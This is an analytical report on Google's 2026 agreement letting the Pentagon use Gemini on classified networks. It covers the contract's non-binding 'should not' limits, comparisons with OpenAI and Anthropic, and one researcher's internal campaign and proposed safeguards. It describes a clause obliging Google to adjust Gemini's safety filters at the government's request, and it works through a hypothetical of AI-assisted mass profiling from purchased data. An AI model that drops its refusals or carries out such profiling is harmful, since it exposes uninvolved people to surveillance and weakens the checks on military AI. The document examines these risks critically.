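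Google may have been close to accepting well before it signed on 27 April. Common Dreams cited a *New York Times* report from late February that the Pentagon was "getting close to making a deal with Google". In early March, Michael listed Google among the companies that had agreed to the Pentagon's terms, though he was still trying to bring its AI into classified settings. He may have meant an agreement in principle, or one limited to unclassified work. Either way, his remark fits poorly with the assurances Turner says he received from managers that Google would not sign.

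Refusing was risky because Hegseth had shown how he might treat a supplier that did, and Google had a lot of other government business to lose. Anthropic's lawyers later argued that if the September ruling stands, other US companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

But the threat was less credible against Google than it had been against Anthropic. The Pentagon was short of suppliers for classified work, and blacklisting Google would have made the shortage worse. Google could also have declined the classified work without asking the Pentagon to accept limits on a system it already depended on. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, defended the designation but granted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a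 company may "criticize the government and decline its business". He objected to suppliers that sell to the military and keep control over lawful uses.

But Amodei had offered to leave too, and Hegseth designated his company anyway. Lin had suspended one designation a month before Google signed, but the D.C. Circuit had left the other in force. So Google's lawyers could not have assured Pichai that the courts would quickly lift a similar designation from Google.

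## What does Google's agreement with the Pentagon allow?

The agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful classified work. It contains a sentence against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but lawyers consulted by reporters think the Pentagon could ignore it without breaching the contract.

### The reported terms

Pentagon staff could already use Gemini for unclassified work. It had been available on GenAI.mil since December 2025, and Google Cloud suggested tasks such as onboarding new personnel and speeding up contract paperwork, according to Axios' *U.S. military to use Google Gemini for new AI platform* (2025). The April agreement amended an earlier contract to extend this access to classified networks. That contract dated from November, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

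The person who spoke to The Information is the source for most of the other terms. Some of the contract's phrases are public word for word, while others are known only from a reporter's paraphrase.

| Subject | What the agreement reportedly provides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Form | An amendment to an existing Pentagon contract | Paraphrase of Google's spokesperson |
| Permitted use | "Any lawful government purpose" | Quoted by The Information |
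| Surveillance and weapons | The AI is "not intended for", and "should not" serve, domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control" | Quoted by The Information |
| Veto | Google has no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making" | Quoted by The Information |
| Safety filters | Google must help adjust them at the government's request | Paraphrased by The Information |
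| Hosting | Gemini runs on networks with no connection to Google's commercial systems | Inferred from how classified networks work |

A Pentagon official also confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

The duty to adjust safety filters could matter more in practice than any other term, but its exact wording is unknown. Filters are the controls that stop a model from answering certain requests. Read narrowly, the duty would only require Google to fix errors, such as a filter that wrongly blocks an army doctor's question about nerve gas. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, reads it much more broadly. He told Nolan that if a safeguard prevents the government from doing something lawful, Google has to remove it. His reading fits the Pentagon's stated aims, but he was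 also relying on press reports.

Google's lack of a veto matters because the contract's other limits are so weak. By itself it is less remarkable, since the clause covers only lawful decisions and a company that sells lorries to the army can't veto how the army uses them.

### "Should not" and "shall not"

Contract drafters normally use "shall" or "will" to impose a duty and "should" to make a recommendation. If a lease says "the tenant shall not keep a dog" and the tenant buys one, the tenant has broken the lease and the landlord can act on it. If the lease said "should not" instead, the clause would be little more than a statement of the landlord's preference.

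In a post quoted in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, Bullock applied the same distinction to Google's contract: "'Should not' imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon." The words "not intended for" are no stronger, since they describe the product's purpose without forbidding anything. A court might read "should" more strictly if the rest of the contract supported that reading, but the clause denying Google a veto makes this less likely.

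Even if the sentence said "shall not", the Pentagon could use Gemini in an autonomous weapon that had "appropriate human oversight and control". The grammar leaves it unclear whether this condition also applies to surveillance. If it does, the sentence does not cover mass surveillance that a human supervises.

This weakness may have come from Google's own proposal. While the talks were under way, The Information reported, citing a source, that Google had proposed language to prevent domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human oversight and control. It is not publicly known whether Google first asked for "shall not" and the Pentagon refused.

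Staff who opposed the deal had already called the proposed safeguards unenforceable, citing a Pentagon policy against letting outsiders impose controls on its AI systems, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026).

The sentence may still have some use. It mentions "target selection", so it covers software that chooses targets for a weapon as well as software inside the weapon. If the Pentagon asked Google for help with such a system, a Google manager could cite the sentence as a reason to hesitate, but couldn't use it to make the Pentagon stop.

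### How the limits compare with OpenAI's and Anthropic's

The table compares Google's reported limits with the contract wording that OpenAI has published and the limits that Anthropic defended.

| Subject | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight | Its AI will not independently direct them where law or policy requires human control | Banned |
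| Domestic surveillance | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data | Mass surveillance of Americans banned |
| Safety filters | Google helps adjust them on request | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Anthropic cannot alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it |
| Supplier's view of the use | Probably none | OpenAI says it can check for itself | None |

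OpenAI obtained stronger limits on surveillance than Google did. Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to give "some kind of contractual guarantee" against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, and that Google's did not. Turner wrote in a post that Transformer quotes, "If OpenAI offered a fig leaf, Google said 'imagine we offered a fig leaf.'" Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

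The comparison is closer on weapons. OpenAI's clause is binding, but only where some other rule already requires human control. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) also cited Supreme Court precedent and the leading treatise on American contract law to question OpenAI's assurance that the contract locks in the rules in force at signing. Google's sentence doesn't depend on other rules, but it doesn't bind the Pentagon.

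Bullock also warned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine the published assurances. The same could be true of Google's contract, of which only a few phrases are public.

### What "lawful" allows in weapons

The Pentagon says it has no interest in developing weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Reuters. The Decoder notes that the Pentagon has not ruled out fully autonomous weapons. Both statements can be true because a human can be involved without approving each attack.

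The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

For example, an army unit might be looking for rocket launchers hidden along a road. The commander chooses a ten-kilometre stretch, sets a two-hour limit and restricts a drone to attacking vehicles that its software identifies as launchers. The drone finds one and fires without further human approval. It is an autonomous weapon, but it could comply with the directive if it had passed the reviews, because the commander judged where, when and against what to use force. The attack would also have to obey the law of war, which, among other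 things, forbids deliberate attacks on civilians.

Well before the launch, Gemini could search aerial images for places where launchers might be hiding, or help write the recognition software. Under Google's contract, the question would then be whether the commander's choices amounted to "appropriate human oversight and control". According to The Decoder, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, pointed out that this phrase doesn't necessarily require a human between identifying a target and ordering fire. Since Google has no veto, the Pentagon would in practice decide what was appropriate.

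Human approval can also become a formality. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" for AI weapons. It argues that a human operator without a few seconds to think is a rubber stamp, according to Axios. The reported wording of Google's contract does not exclude a system in which an officer approves a new target every second.

Gemini is unlikely to fly a drone soon. A Google DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously to Nolan said current language models are too slow and too large to run on one. The researcher was more worried that if companies get used to supplying general-purpose models with few conditions, they may find it hard to tighten the terms once the models can do more.

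### What "lawful" allows in surveillance

Legal experts told Nolan that the American authorities may buy commercially available data from brokers and feed it to AI systems, even though several laws appear to rule out mass surveillance of citizens. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, and statutes such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 restrict intelligence gathering. But an agency that buys records has not forced anyone to hand them over.

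Suppose a military intelligence agency fears that foreign spies are recruiting people around a naval base. It buys a year of location records that phone apps collected in the nearby city. The records contain device numbers but no names. An analyst asks Gemini to find every device that regularly comes near the base and work out where each one is overnight. Gemini then matches those addresses with property records and searches other purchased data for debts or foreign relatives. It produces a ranked list of thousands of residents who might be open to recruitment, almost none of whom had given the agency any reason for suspicion.

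Each purchase in this example might also have been lawful ten years ago. But connecting the records by hand would have taken analysts so long that an agency would have had to choose whom to investigate. AI makes it practical to investigate everyone. The same method would work on people who had attended a protest, although singling them out for their opinions would raise further constitutional objections.

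The limits in Google's contract might not apply to the naval base example. The agency could describe the work as AI profiling of data it already owned rather than surveillance, and add that an analyst supervised it. If Gemini's filters blocked the request, the agency could ask Google to adjust them. OpenAI's March additions address this case better because they specifically mention purchased data.

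Jeff Dean had taken a stricter view of the law in February, when he wrote in a post quoted by Transformer that mass surveillance "violates the Fourth Amendment". If the courts agreed with him about purchased data, the word "lawful" would be enough to exclude such profiling, without a separate ban in the contract. Until they do, the agency's own lawyers will usually decide whether the profiling may go ahead.

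### What "only API access" means

Turner says managers often reassured staff that the military would get "only API access". An API, or application programming interface, lets one program request something from another. A business that uses Gemini through an API normally sends its questions to Google's servers, which run the model and return the answers. This lets Google scan for forbidden uses and suspend customers who break the rules.

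The new systems will run on isolated networks, up to Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Google cannot see the questions the Pentagon asks on these networks, according to The Next Web.

Turner guesses that Google delivers servers with Gemini on them to a secure government data centre, where military software sends them requests through an API. If so, the managers' phrase would be accurate but misleading, because an API determines how other software reaches the model and works the same way whether the model is in Google's building or the Pentagon's.

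Neither Google nor the Pentagon has confirmed Turner's guess. Google told the Washington Examiner that it was providing API access to its commercial models "including on Google infrastructure", which suggests at least some of the equipment belongs to Google. The company might, for example, run an isolated data centre with its own security-cleared employees. Those employees could perhaps see how the system was performing and some of the questions people asked it. But secrecy rules would stop them from describing a troubling use to colleagues without clearance, including most of the people who might object.

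Google could learn a little about the military's use of Gemini from the Pentagon's requests to change filters. If officers asked for Gemini to stop refusing questions about blast damage in cities, Google would have a fair idea of the kind of work they were doing, but it would not know which city they were asking about or whether anyone attacked it.

Google provides API access to its models, which a spokesperson said stopped short of developing custom models for the Pentagon, according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Google's duty to adjust its filters weakens this distinction, since a commercial model with its refusals removed for one customer is partly custom.

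OpenAI says its set-up, which includes classifiers (programs that flag suspicious requests), lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. The public cannot check that claim, and The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect any proof. Still, OpenAI has described a method, which Google has not publicly done for its classified work.

### Google's defence

On the Monday Google signed the agreement, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, put a short note in a routine internal newsletter. He wrote that Google supported "the consensus that has emerged in the field regarding lawful use of AI", but did not mention an agreement, according to Transformer.

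Walker gave a fuller defence in a memo on Tuesday, after the news broke. "We have proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days," he wrote, as quoted in *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026). He argued that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to a Financial Times report cited in *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*. He also said Google agreed that current AI tools were not appropriate for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. He still did not confirm that the contract existed or explain how Google would check the Pentagon's conduct. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office, noted that this was a "very different response" from the one Google gave over Project Maven.

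Google's agreement lets the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose, which includes choosing targets. In public, Google stressed less contentious work, with its spokesperson telling the Washington Examiner that the company applied its expertise to logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. Many employees who object to autonomous weapons would gladly help with these military needs, but a contract meant only for those five purposes could have listed them.

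Google's appeal to consensus has a similar problem. If Google and the Pentagon both oppose these uses, the Pentagon should have had little reason to refuse a binding ban. The Pentagon says it objects to a private company having the final say, even over things the Pentagon does not intend to do. That may explain why Google could not get a ban. It also means the consensus protects people only as long as the Pentagon continues to oppose these uses.

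Google's claim to be following industry practice gained some support on 1 May, when the Pentagon named eight companies that would supply AI to its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, but not Anthropic. The Pentagon presented the range of suppliers as a way to avoid depending on any one of them. The announcement contained no limits on weapons or surveillance.

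The Pentagon has so many suppliers that it would probably have obtained capable AI even if Google had refused. Google's decision therefore matters less to what the military can do, though the terms are no safer as a result. Turner also points out that the terms became standard partly because Google accepted them. When Google signed, four days before the announcement, OpenAI and xAI were the only other AI developers known to have accepted similar terms for classified work.

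### The drone contest that Google left

Google had earlier entered a more specific military project, a Pentagon contest offering $100 million in prizes for technology to control swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Its submission was among the successful ones, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

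Google's official explanation to the Pentagon was that it lacked resources. According to UAS Vision, a Google spokesperson later said the company wanted to focus on "initiatives where our models are most effective" and did not answer Bloomberg's questions about the review. Several employees who had worked on the submission were disappointed. The review probably influenced the decision, but the records Bloomberg described do not show that it was the only reason.

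The contest called for software that would turn a commander's spoken word, such as "left", into instructions for the swarm. Later stages covered "target-related awareness and sharing" and then "launch to termination", which suggests that the finished system would help carry out attacks. The Pentagon selected OpenAI, xAI and Palantir, among others. Anthropic also applied because it judged that its proposal did not cross its red lines, but the Pentagon did not choose it. Google was therefore more cautious on this project than Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms.

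Turner acknowledges that Google's ethics review can stop at least some projects. The review could stop the swarm project because the Pentagon had described it in advance. Under the April agreement, an officer who wanted Gemini's help with software for a similar swarm would not have to tell Google what the software was for.

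## How did Turner try to stop the agreement from inside?

Turner's main plan was to persuade someone whose departure would badly hurt Google to confront Sundar Pichai, and he chose Jeff Dean. He also lobbied well-known scientists outside the company, rallied colleagues and wrote to Demis Hassabis. When he started in January, though, he was trying to stop sales to the Department of Homeland Security, not the Pentagon.

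### The Homeland Security contracts

In January 2026, Department of Homeland Security officers shot and killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti. Turner looked into which technology companies supplied the agencies involved and concluded that Microsoft and Amazon did more for them than Google, but *Why I Left Google DeepMind* lists several things Google had done. The department's 2025 inventory of its AI uses named Google among the suppliers of generative AI that "improve the operational efficiency" of its work. The department's Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought Google's cloud services through intermediaries such as the contractor ITC Federal. In October 2025, Google removed apps that warned people of ICE activity. Turner also says Google gave ICE a student protester's account without first notifying the student, even though its terms of service had promised to do so.

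By Turner's account, Google replies that immigration agents are only using commercially available cloud services. Turner objected to Google selling ICE anything at all, and this reply addresses only whether Google built something special for ICE. Google later made a similar argument about Gemini, stressing that the Pentagon was getting its commercial models.

Turner tried to keep his appeals from being divisive. When he wrote to Google's leaders in February, he said he had no objection to working with lawful administrations of either party, and that he was worried about human rights and due process. His later petition, as the press reported it, dealt only with weapons and surveillance. One reader who commented on the essay still thought it counterproductive to mix AI safety with a subject as divisive as immigration.

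### One engineer instead of a hundred

Google had ignored a large petition about its work for immigration enforcement, so Turner doubted another would help. He also ruled out sit-ins and strikes because he thought the company had learned to withstand them.

Turner did not expect much even from a mass resignation. He reasoned that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers left, because AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace. If some of those people were ready to leave, Pichai would face a business problem, whatever he thought of their ethics. Turner first thought he would need ten of them, but then he remembered that Dean had publicly condemned ICE and decided that Dean alone might be enough.

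Pichai could also have broken up a larger group, which he could not do with one person acting alone. If several senior researchers told him they would resign together, he could offer the most senior of them retention bonuses of, say, $15 million each. If only a few accepted, the rest would no longer know who was still committed. Each might then decide that resigning alone would change nothing, and stay.

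But such a plan fails completely if the one person it depends on declines, and Turner knew that a chief scientist cannot threaten to resign over every disagreement. He also had to assume that Pichai would rather anger the Trump administration than lose Dean. When Dean left in August, Pichai tried over several meetings to keep him and his colleagues, according to a news report that Turner added to his essay. So Turner was probably right about how much Google valued Dean, but it is unclear whether Pichai would have given up the Pentagon agreement to keep him.

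On 9 February Turner messaged Dean directly, said he wanted Google to stop supplying Homeland Security, and asked whether Dean agreed and how he could help. Dean suggested writing to Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian. Turner emailed all three, urging them to end Google's work with ICE and the wider department, including sales through intermediaries. None of them replied, so Turner asked Dean to lunch, and Dean agreed to meet a few weeks later.

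### The conference in Paris

By the time of that lunch, Turner had a more urgent request. On the morning of 25 February, he read about the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic while in Paris for a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a non-profit that aims to be "a unified voice" for its field. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist whose Berkeley centre had employed Turner, chairs the association's steering committee, and one of its working groups dealt with "autonomous weapons and escalation". Turner expected the ultimatum to be the main topic that day, but he says nobody else brought it up with him.

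Turner wanted the researchers there to defend Anthropic's right to do business without threats, and to call for real standards on AI in weapons and surveillance. He thought their views would influence staff at Google DeepMind, who might then press their company to refuse. He caught Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the most-cited living computer scientist, as Bengio was leaving the building. Bengio told him to send an email. Bengio's office soon replied, without giving a reason, that he would not make a statement.

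Russell was more encouraging. By Turner's account, he agreed over lunch to make a statement, call a vote of the association, and try to bring in Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Mark Nitzberg, the association's interim executive director, then texted Turner the plan. The poll would close on Thursday night, the day before Anthropic's deadline. If two-thirds of the members were in favour, Russell would sign a statement on the association's behalf; otherwise, he would sign one in his own name and let others add theirs.

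Turner recorded the closing session and has published a transcript of parts of it. He asked Russell what he would say to companies such as Google and OpenAI that were still negotiating. Russell said the association was "likely to be polling" its members on whether to support Anthropic. He called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" and thought the law should protect a company's right to refuse a sale "without threat of economic destruction". But he said it was "up to them" whether Google and OpenAI should take the same stand as Anthropic. Nitzberg told the audience that the association would ask its members for their opinions and directed everyone else to the membership desk. When he asked for a show of hands, nearly everyone supported a statement. Turner paid $75 to join so that he could vote.

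The poll never took place. On Thursday Nitzberg told Turner that the association would have to act after Anthropic's deadline, and by Friday Turner had learned that neither Russell nor the association would act at all. He says Nitzberg gave him a changing list of reasons:

- The association needed more time to draft a statement.
- It did not know which principle to cite.
- Joining a news story about Anthropic and the Pentagon had "pros and cons".
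- It wanted to improve its procedures for such situations first.
- Anthropic had made a statement of its own, so the association no longer needed to.

Neither Russell nor the association appears to have answered the essay in public, so these reasons come only from Turner's summary of private messages.

The transcript supports part of his complaint. Nitzberg told a full hall, without conditions, that the association would ask its members, and some people may have paid to join because he said so. Russell was more careful and said the association would try to hold an online poll "if we have time". Turner acknowledges that Russell repeatedly made this reservation.

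The statement they discussed was also narrower than the one Turner wanted. It would have defended suppliers' freedom to refuse the Pentagon without saying that they should. Someone could support that freedom without objecting to Google accepting the Pentagon's terms. Turner was surprised that Russell, after a decade of campaigning against autonomous weapons, did not go further.

Turner points out that Russell, Bengio, Hinton and Nitzberg all signed the September 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines, which listed lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance among the uses of AI that governments should prohibit by international agreement. He argues that these scientists went quiet once defending red lines meant opposing a specific government, though signing an appeal for a treaty did not oblige them to take sides in one company's contract dispute.

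Other campaigners did speak. Day and Manson report in *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* that Nicole Van Rooijen, who directs the Stop Killer Robots coalition of more than 270 civil society groups, called Anthropic's standards "a bare minimum of responsible conduct, not cause for celebration". The coalition was already alarmed that Anthropic took part in AI-enabled military systems at all. Its response lends some support to Nitzberg's worry about "pros and cons", since a statement supporting Anthropic could look like approval of its other military work. It also suggests a way around the problem, because the coalition criticised the company while treating its limits as the minimum anyone should accept.

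Lack of time explains the association's silence before Anthropic's deadline, but Google did not sign for another two months. Turner says he messaged Nitzberg many times during that period and asked for things that needed no poll. Russell could have contacted people at Google privately, or just introduced Turner to them. On 30 March Turner wrote that he would still like to find a way to pursue "our shared goals". Nitzberg did not reply, but he refunded the $75 when Turner asked.

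### Posts, hearts and a petition

On 26 February, the day after the closing session, Turner posted in Google DeepMind's internal channel for current events. He had read that Google was close to an "all lawful use" agreement for classified work and had already accepted such terms for unclassified work. He told colleagues that the word "lawful" had comforted him until he considered what the Pentagon called lawful, such as the killing of more than 150 people in boats off Venezuela, most of whom he thought were probably innocent fishermen. He urged the industry to "stand strong with Anthropic" and asked how staff could make sure that Google's AI Principles held firm. Google had removed the ban on weapons from those principles a year earlier.

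More than 125 people responded with a heart. Turner kept posting, and *Why I Left Google DeepMind* explains what he hoped to gain. He wanted to make it harder for Google's leaders to stay silent. He also knew that some senior people read the channel, so he could make strategic arguments there that would have seemed presumptuous in a direct message from a research scientist. Employees who are uneasy about a contract may keep quiet because everyone else seems content. The hearts show them that many others are uneasy too, and that those others can also see this.

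Turner used the channel to prepare colleagues for weak safeguards by criticising in detail the protections in OpenAI's agreement. If Google later offered something similar, staff would be harder to reassure, and signing would do more damage to morale. Some of his later posts let people hint that they might leave while still being able to deny it. Turner understood that Google disliked open organising in its large channels, so he noted who had reacted with hearts and approached them privately.

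Turner asked colleagues to sign a petition to Dean. He reasoned that Dean already understood the moral stakes but might not feel that stopping the agreement was his job, and that a letter from his own staff could change that. With a few friends, Turner collected about 250 signatures from Google DeepMind and Google's research staff in a day or two. The *New York Times* counted more than 100, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. The newspaper's reporters may have seen an earlier version. Turner says he never spoke to journalists during the campaign and had told signatories not to share the text.

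The signatories asked Dean to do "everything in your power to stop any deal" that crossed two red lines, as quoted in Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear*. The red lines were using Gemini to help surveil American citizens and using it to run autonomous weapons without human oversight. In a footnote, the signatories said many of them opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world, but had left this out "to increase the probability of achieving our request".

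Turner regrets limiting the demand to Americans. The limit matched Anthropic's red line, which made the demand easier to present as a reasonable common standard, but it also gave up protections for foreigners before anyone had asked for that concession. He later wrote stronger protections for them into his own proposal.

A separate open letter asked the leaders of both Google and OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's demands. By that Thursday evening, more than 160 people from Google and 40 from OpenAI had signed, some anonymously (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). By 10 March, the total was nearly 900 (Nolan, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, 2026). Google's parent company employed nearly 200,000 people, so even 900 signers would be a tiny share of its workforce. That fits Turner's view that the number of names would not sway Pichai.

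### The brief for Anthropic

Anthropic sued the Pentagon on 9 March, and within hours employees of its competitors filed an amicus brief in support. The non-profit Protect Democracy had organised the brief, which carried 37 signatures from Google and OpenAI employees, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. Turner counts 18 signatures from Google DeepMind and says he was responsible for eight. He says the number was low because the effort was impromptu. He also asked Dean, with encouragement from one of the organisers, and Dean signed.

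The signatories argued, as experts at rival companies, that Anthropic's technical and policy concerns were legitimate. They also warned that the effort to "punish one of the leading US AI companies" would damage American competitiveness (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*). That argument could appeal to a judge or an official with no strong view on autonomous weapons.

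The court docket, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, describes the signatories as employees "in Their Personal Capacities", so Dean's signature did not commit Google to anything. It was still the most public step any Google executive took, and Turner credits him with breaking the company's silence. Some Pentagon officials reportedly became more wary of Google as a result.

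*Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) allowed this brief and four others. Microsoft (2026) had filed one of them in its own name on 10 March. Turner sent several memos to Google's legal department suggesting that Google do the same. He argued that if Google let the threat against Anthropic stand, the government could use it in every future negotiation with Google. Anthropic's disclosure to the court also listed Google as an affiliate, which gave the company another reason to care about the case. But Google did not file a brief.

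Employees of Google and OpenAI returned to the case in June, after Turner had left. This time they told the court about the risks of lethal autonomous weapons without human oversight, according to Briseño (2026) in *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud*.

### The memo and the lunch

Throughout March, senior managers kept telling Turner not to worry, saying that Google's leaders cared about these issues too and would not sign an "all lawful use" agreement. He thought Google would sign unless someone forced its leaders to refuse, and wrote a memo explaining why. Google had already complied with the government when less was at stake, as with the student protester's account. It held a large share of government contracts, and its AI Principles had become vague. It was also exposed to antitrust cases, and he did not trust the Justice Department under Trump to treat the company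 fairly.

The Pentagon's deadline of 8 July gave Turner another reason to doubt the managers, because Google could not wait for the pressure to pass. He circulated the memo widely but, as far as he could tell, persuaded none of the managers. Google did sign, as he had predicted. It is not known which of the pressures he listed influenced Pichai, and the managers may have sincerely believed what they told Turner.

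Turner prepared for his lunch with Dean as if he would be negotiating with Pichai. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner reasoned that Dean would have to resign to keep it if Google accepted the Pentagon's terms. Turner therefore did not think he had to persuade Dean to make a new commitment. So that Dean would not feel alone, Turner brought the petition's support and sounded out several senior colleagues, who signalled that they would support Dean if he confronted Pichai.

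Turner also worried that Dean would be unprepared if the confrontation went well. Pichai might ask Dean what would persuade him to stay. If Dean could only answer that Google should not sign a bad deal, he might get vague promises or a contract that merely looked better. Turner therefore took holiday to write the Framework, which would give Dean something definite to ask for. He had specialists in military and surveillance law comment on it. One of them, a leading expert on how people and AI work together in combat, called it "actually pretty good" and suggested improvements.

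Turner and Dean met on 17 March at Google's offices in Mountain View. Turner brought the Framework but was ready to drop it if Dean, who knew far more about the company, had a better plan. He proposed that Dean lead the Review Body, the internal panel the Framework would create. Dean did not take up the idea.

Turner discloses little else about the lunch. He does not quote private remarks without permission, and he describes private conversations as little as he can. This protects Dean's confidence, but it may also leave out facts in Dean's favour, such as doubts about the proposal or plans of his own. Turner had expected the attempt to fail but thought the odds were good enough to try.

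### The proposal goes to Hassabis

Without Dean, the Framework was much less likely to succeed. Turner spent about a week trying to pass it up the management chain. He learned that one senior person, whom he does not name, was working hard to stop the agreement.

Turner next looked to Hassabis. He thought Hassabis might secure some of the proposal's transparency measures if he pushed for them, because Hassabis had once fought Pichai for DeepMind's independence and had signed the 2018 pledge. Turner did not expect him to resign over the Pentagon. On 1 April Turner messaged him directly, describing the oversight as advisory, saying that Google could consider the two limits on use separately, and passing on the expert's praise. At worst, Turner expected to hear that he should have gone through his manager.

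Hassabis told Turner to have two senior people in Google DeepMind's policy team evaluate the document. According to *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, they did not respond when Turner sent it, and when he reminded them a few days later, one referred him to more junior staff. He spoke with those staff about a week after that. They seemed excited about the proposal but told him an answer would take months.

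Turner went back to the senior pair, and one asked him to return with updates. He replied that there might not be time. If they thought Hassabis should not look at the Framework again, he would accept that, but he wanted them to decide. He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer their questions. They read the message but did not reply.

Turner never received the evaluation that Hassabis had asked for. He says he still does not know why, and that there may have been a legitimate complication he was unaware of. For example, the two policy staff might have known that the talks were too far along for a new proposal, but been unable to tell him. The agreement was signed less than four weeks after his message to Hassabis, which is little time for a large company to review a 25-page policy, though enough to send a short refusal.

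Turner had also reached a part of Google with limited power over the outcome. Even if the policy team had liked the Framework, Hassabis would have had to persuade Pichai to insist on it. The Pentagon would then almost certainly have rejected its limits, as Turner concedes, and Google would have had to abandon the agreement.

### The letter to Pichai and the signing

In late April, other employees organised a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work. About 600 people signed, including more than 20 principals, directors and vice presidents, according to AI Productivity's *600 Google Employees, Including Senior Leaders, Demand Pentagon AI Block*, which cites the *Washington Post*. Many worked at Google DeepMind. Quartz (2026) reported that the signatories also made a request about how Google should evaluate future military deals.

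Turner signed, although he did not think a ban on classified work was the right limit. It would rule out uses he was willing to accept, such as missile defence, and his own proposal would have allowed many of them. But he thought a ban was better than no limit. Compliance would also be easier to check than under his proposal, because outsiders can often find out whether a company has a classified contract, while hardly anyone can see what the military does under it.

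The organisers compared their campaign with the 2018 revolt over Project Maven. "Maven is not over," they said in a statement quoted by The Next Web, promising to continue until Google drew "clear, enforceable lines". They had far fewer signatures than the 4,000 collected in 2018. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the number kept growing after Google signed the agreement and had reached about 1,000 by early May. The researcher said some colleagues had not heard of the letter because there was no internal communication about the matter.

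Turner heard rumours that weekend that an agreement was close. He wrote to Dean again, offering to work through the weekend, outside the normal reporting lines, on anything Dean thought would help, but the offer made no difference. Quartz covered the letter on Monday 27 April, and news of the signed agreement broke the same day.

At 11:45 that night Turner read the news in a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. He says Google never announced the agreement to its staff, and the researcher who spoke to Nolan complained that the company had made it "in the dark". Turner then criticised his employer on X, calling the agreement "shameful" and describing its limits as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". He had expected Google to sign, but was surprised that it had not obtained a single binding limit.

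## What safeguards did Turner propose, and could they have worked?

Turner proposed two limits on how governments could use Google's AI, and a panel of senior staff to check contracts against them. The limits are far stricter than the sentence in Google's agreement, and the Pentagon would probably have refused them. They could therefore have worked mainly by giving Google a clear point at which to walk away.

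Turner published the proposal as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, which any supplier of AI and cloud services could adopt. It covers American agencies that can watch, detain or use force against people, from the Pentagon to a town's police department. It also covers other countries' armed forces, intelligence services and police. The version he showed senior Google staff covered only governments in the Fourteen Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of the United States and 13 allies. The published limits do not apply to ordinary computing and storage, so Google could have continued selling those to ICE, the sales that prompted Turner's campaign.

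Turner says the specialists he consulted broadly said the document was good, but he does not name them or publish their comments, so readers can't tell whether that praise covered every part. He also used a language model to help with the legal wording.

### Standard 1: human control over each use of force

Under Standard 1, the company's AI may not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets "unless appropriate human control is exercised over each specific engagement decision". Google's contract contains a similar phrase but, as far as the public knows, does not define it. Turner's definition requires an identifiable, legally accountable person to form an independent judgement about each attack, considering the nature of the target, the danger to civilians and the law of war. A named commander must also answer for how the system behaves overall.

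A drone that picks its own targets within limits set by its commander would fail this test because no person decides on each attack. It could still comply with the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

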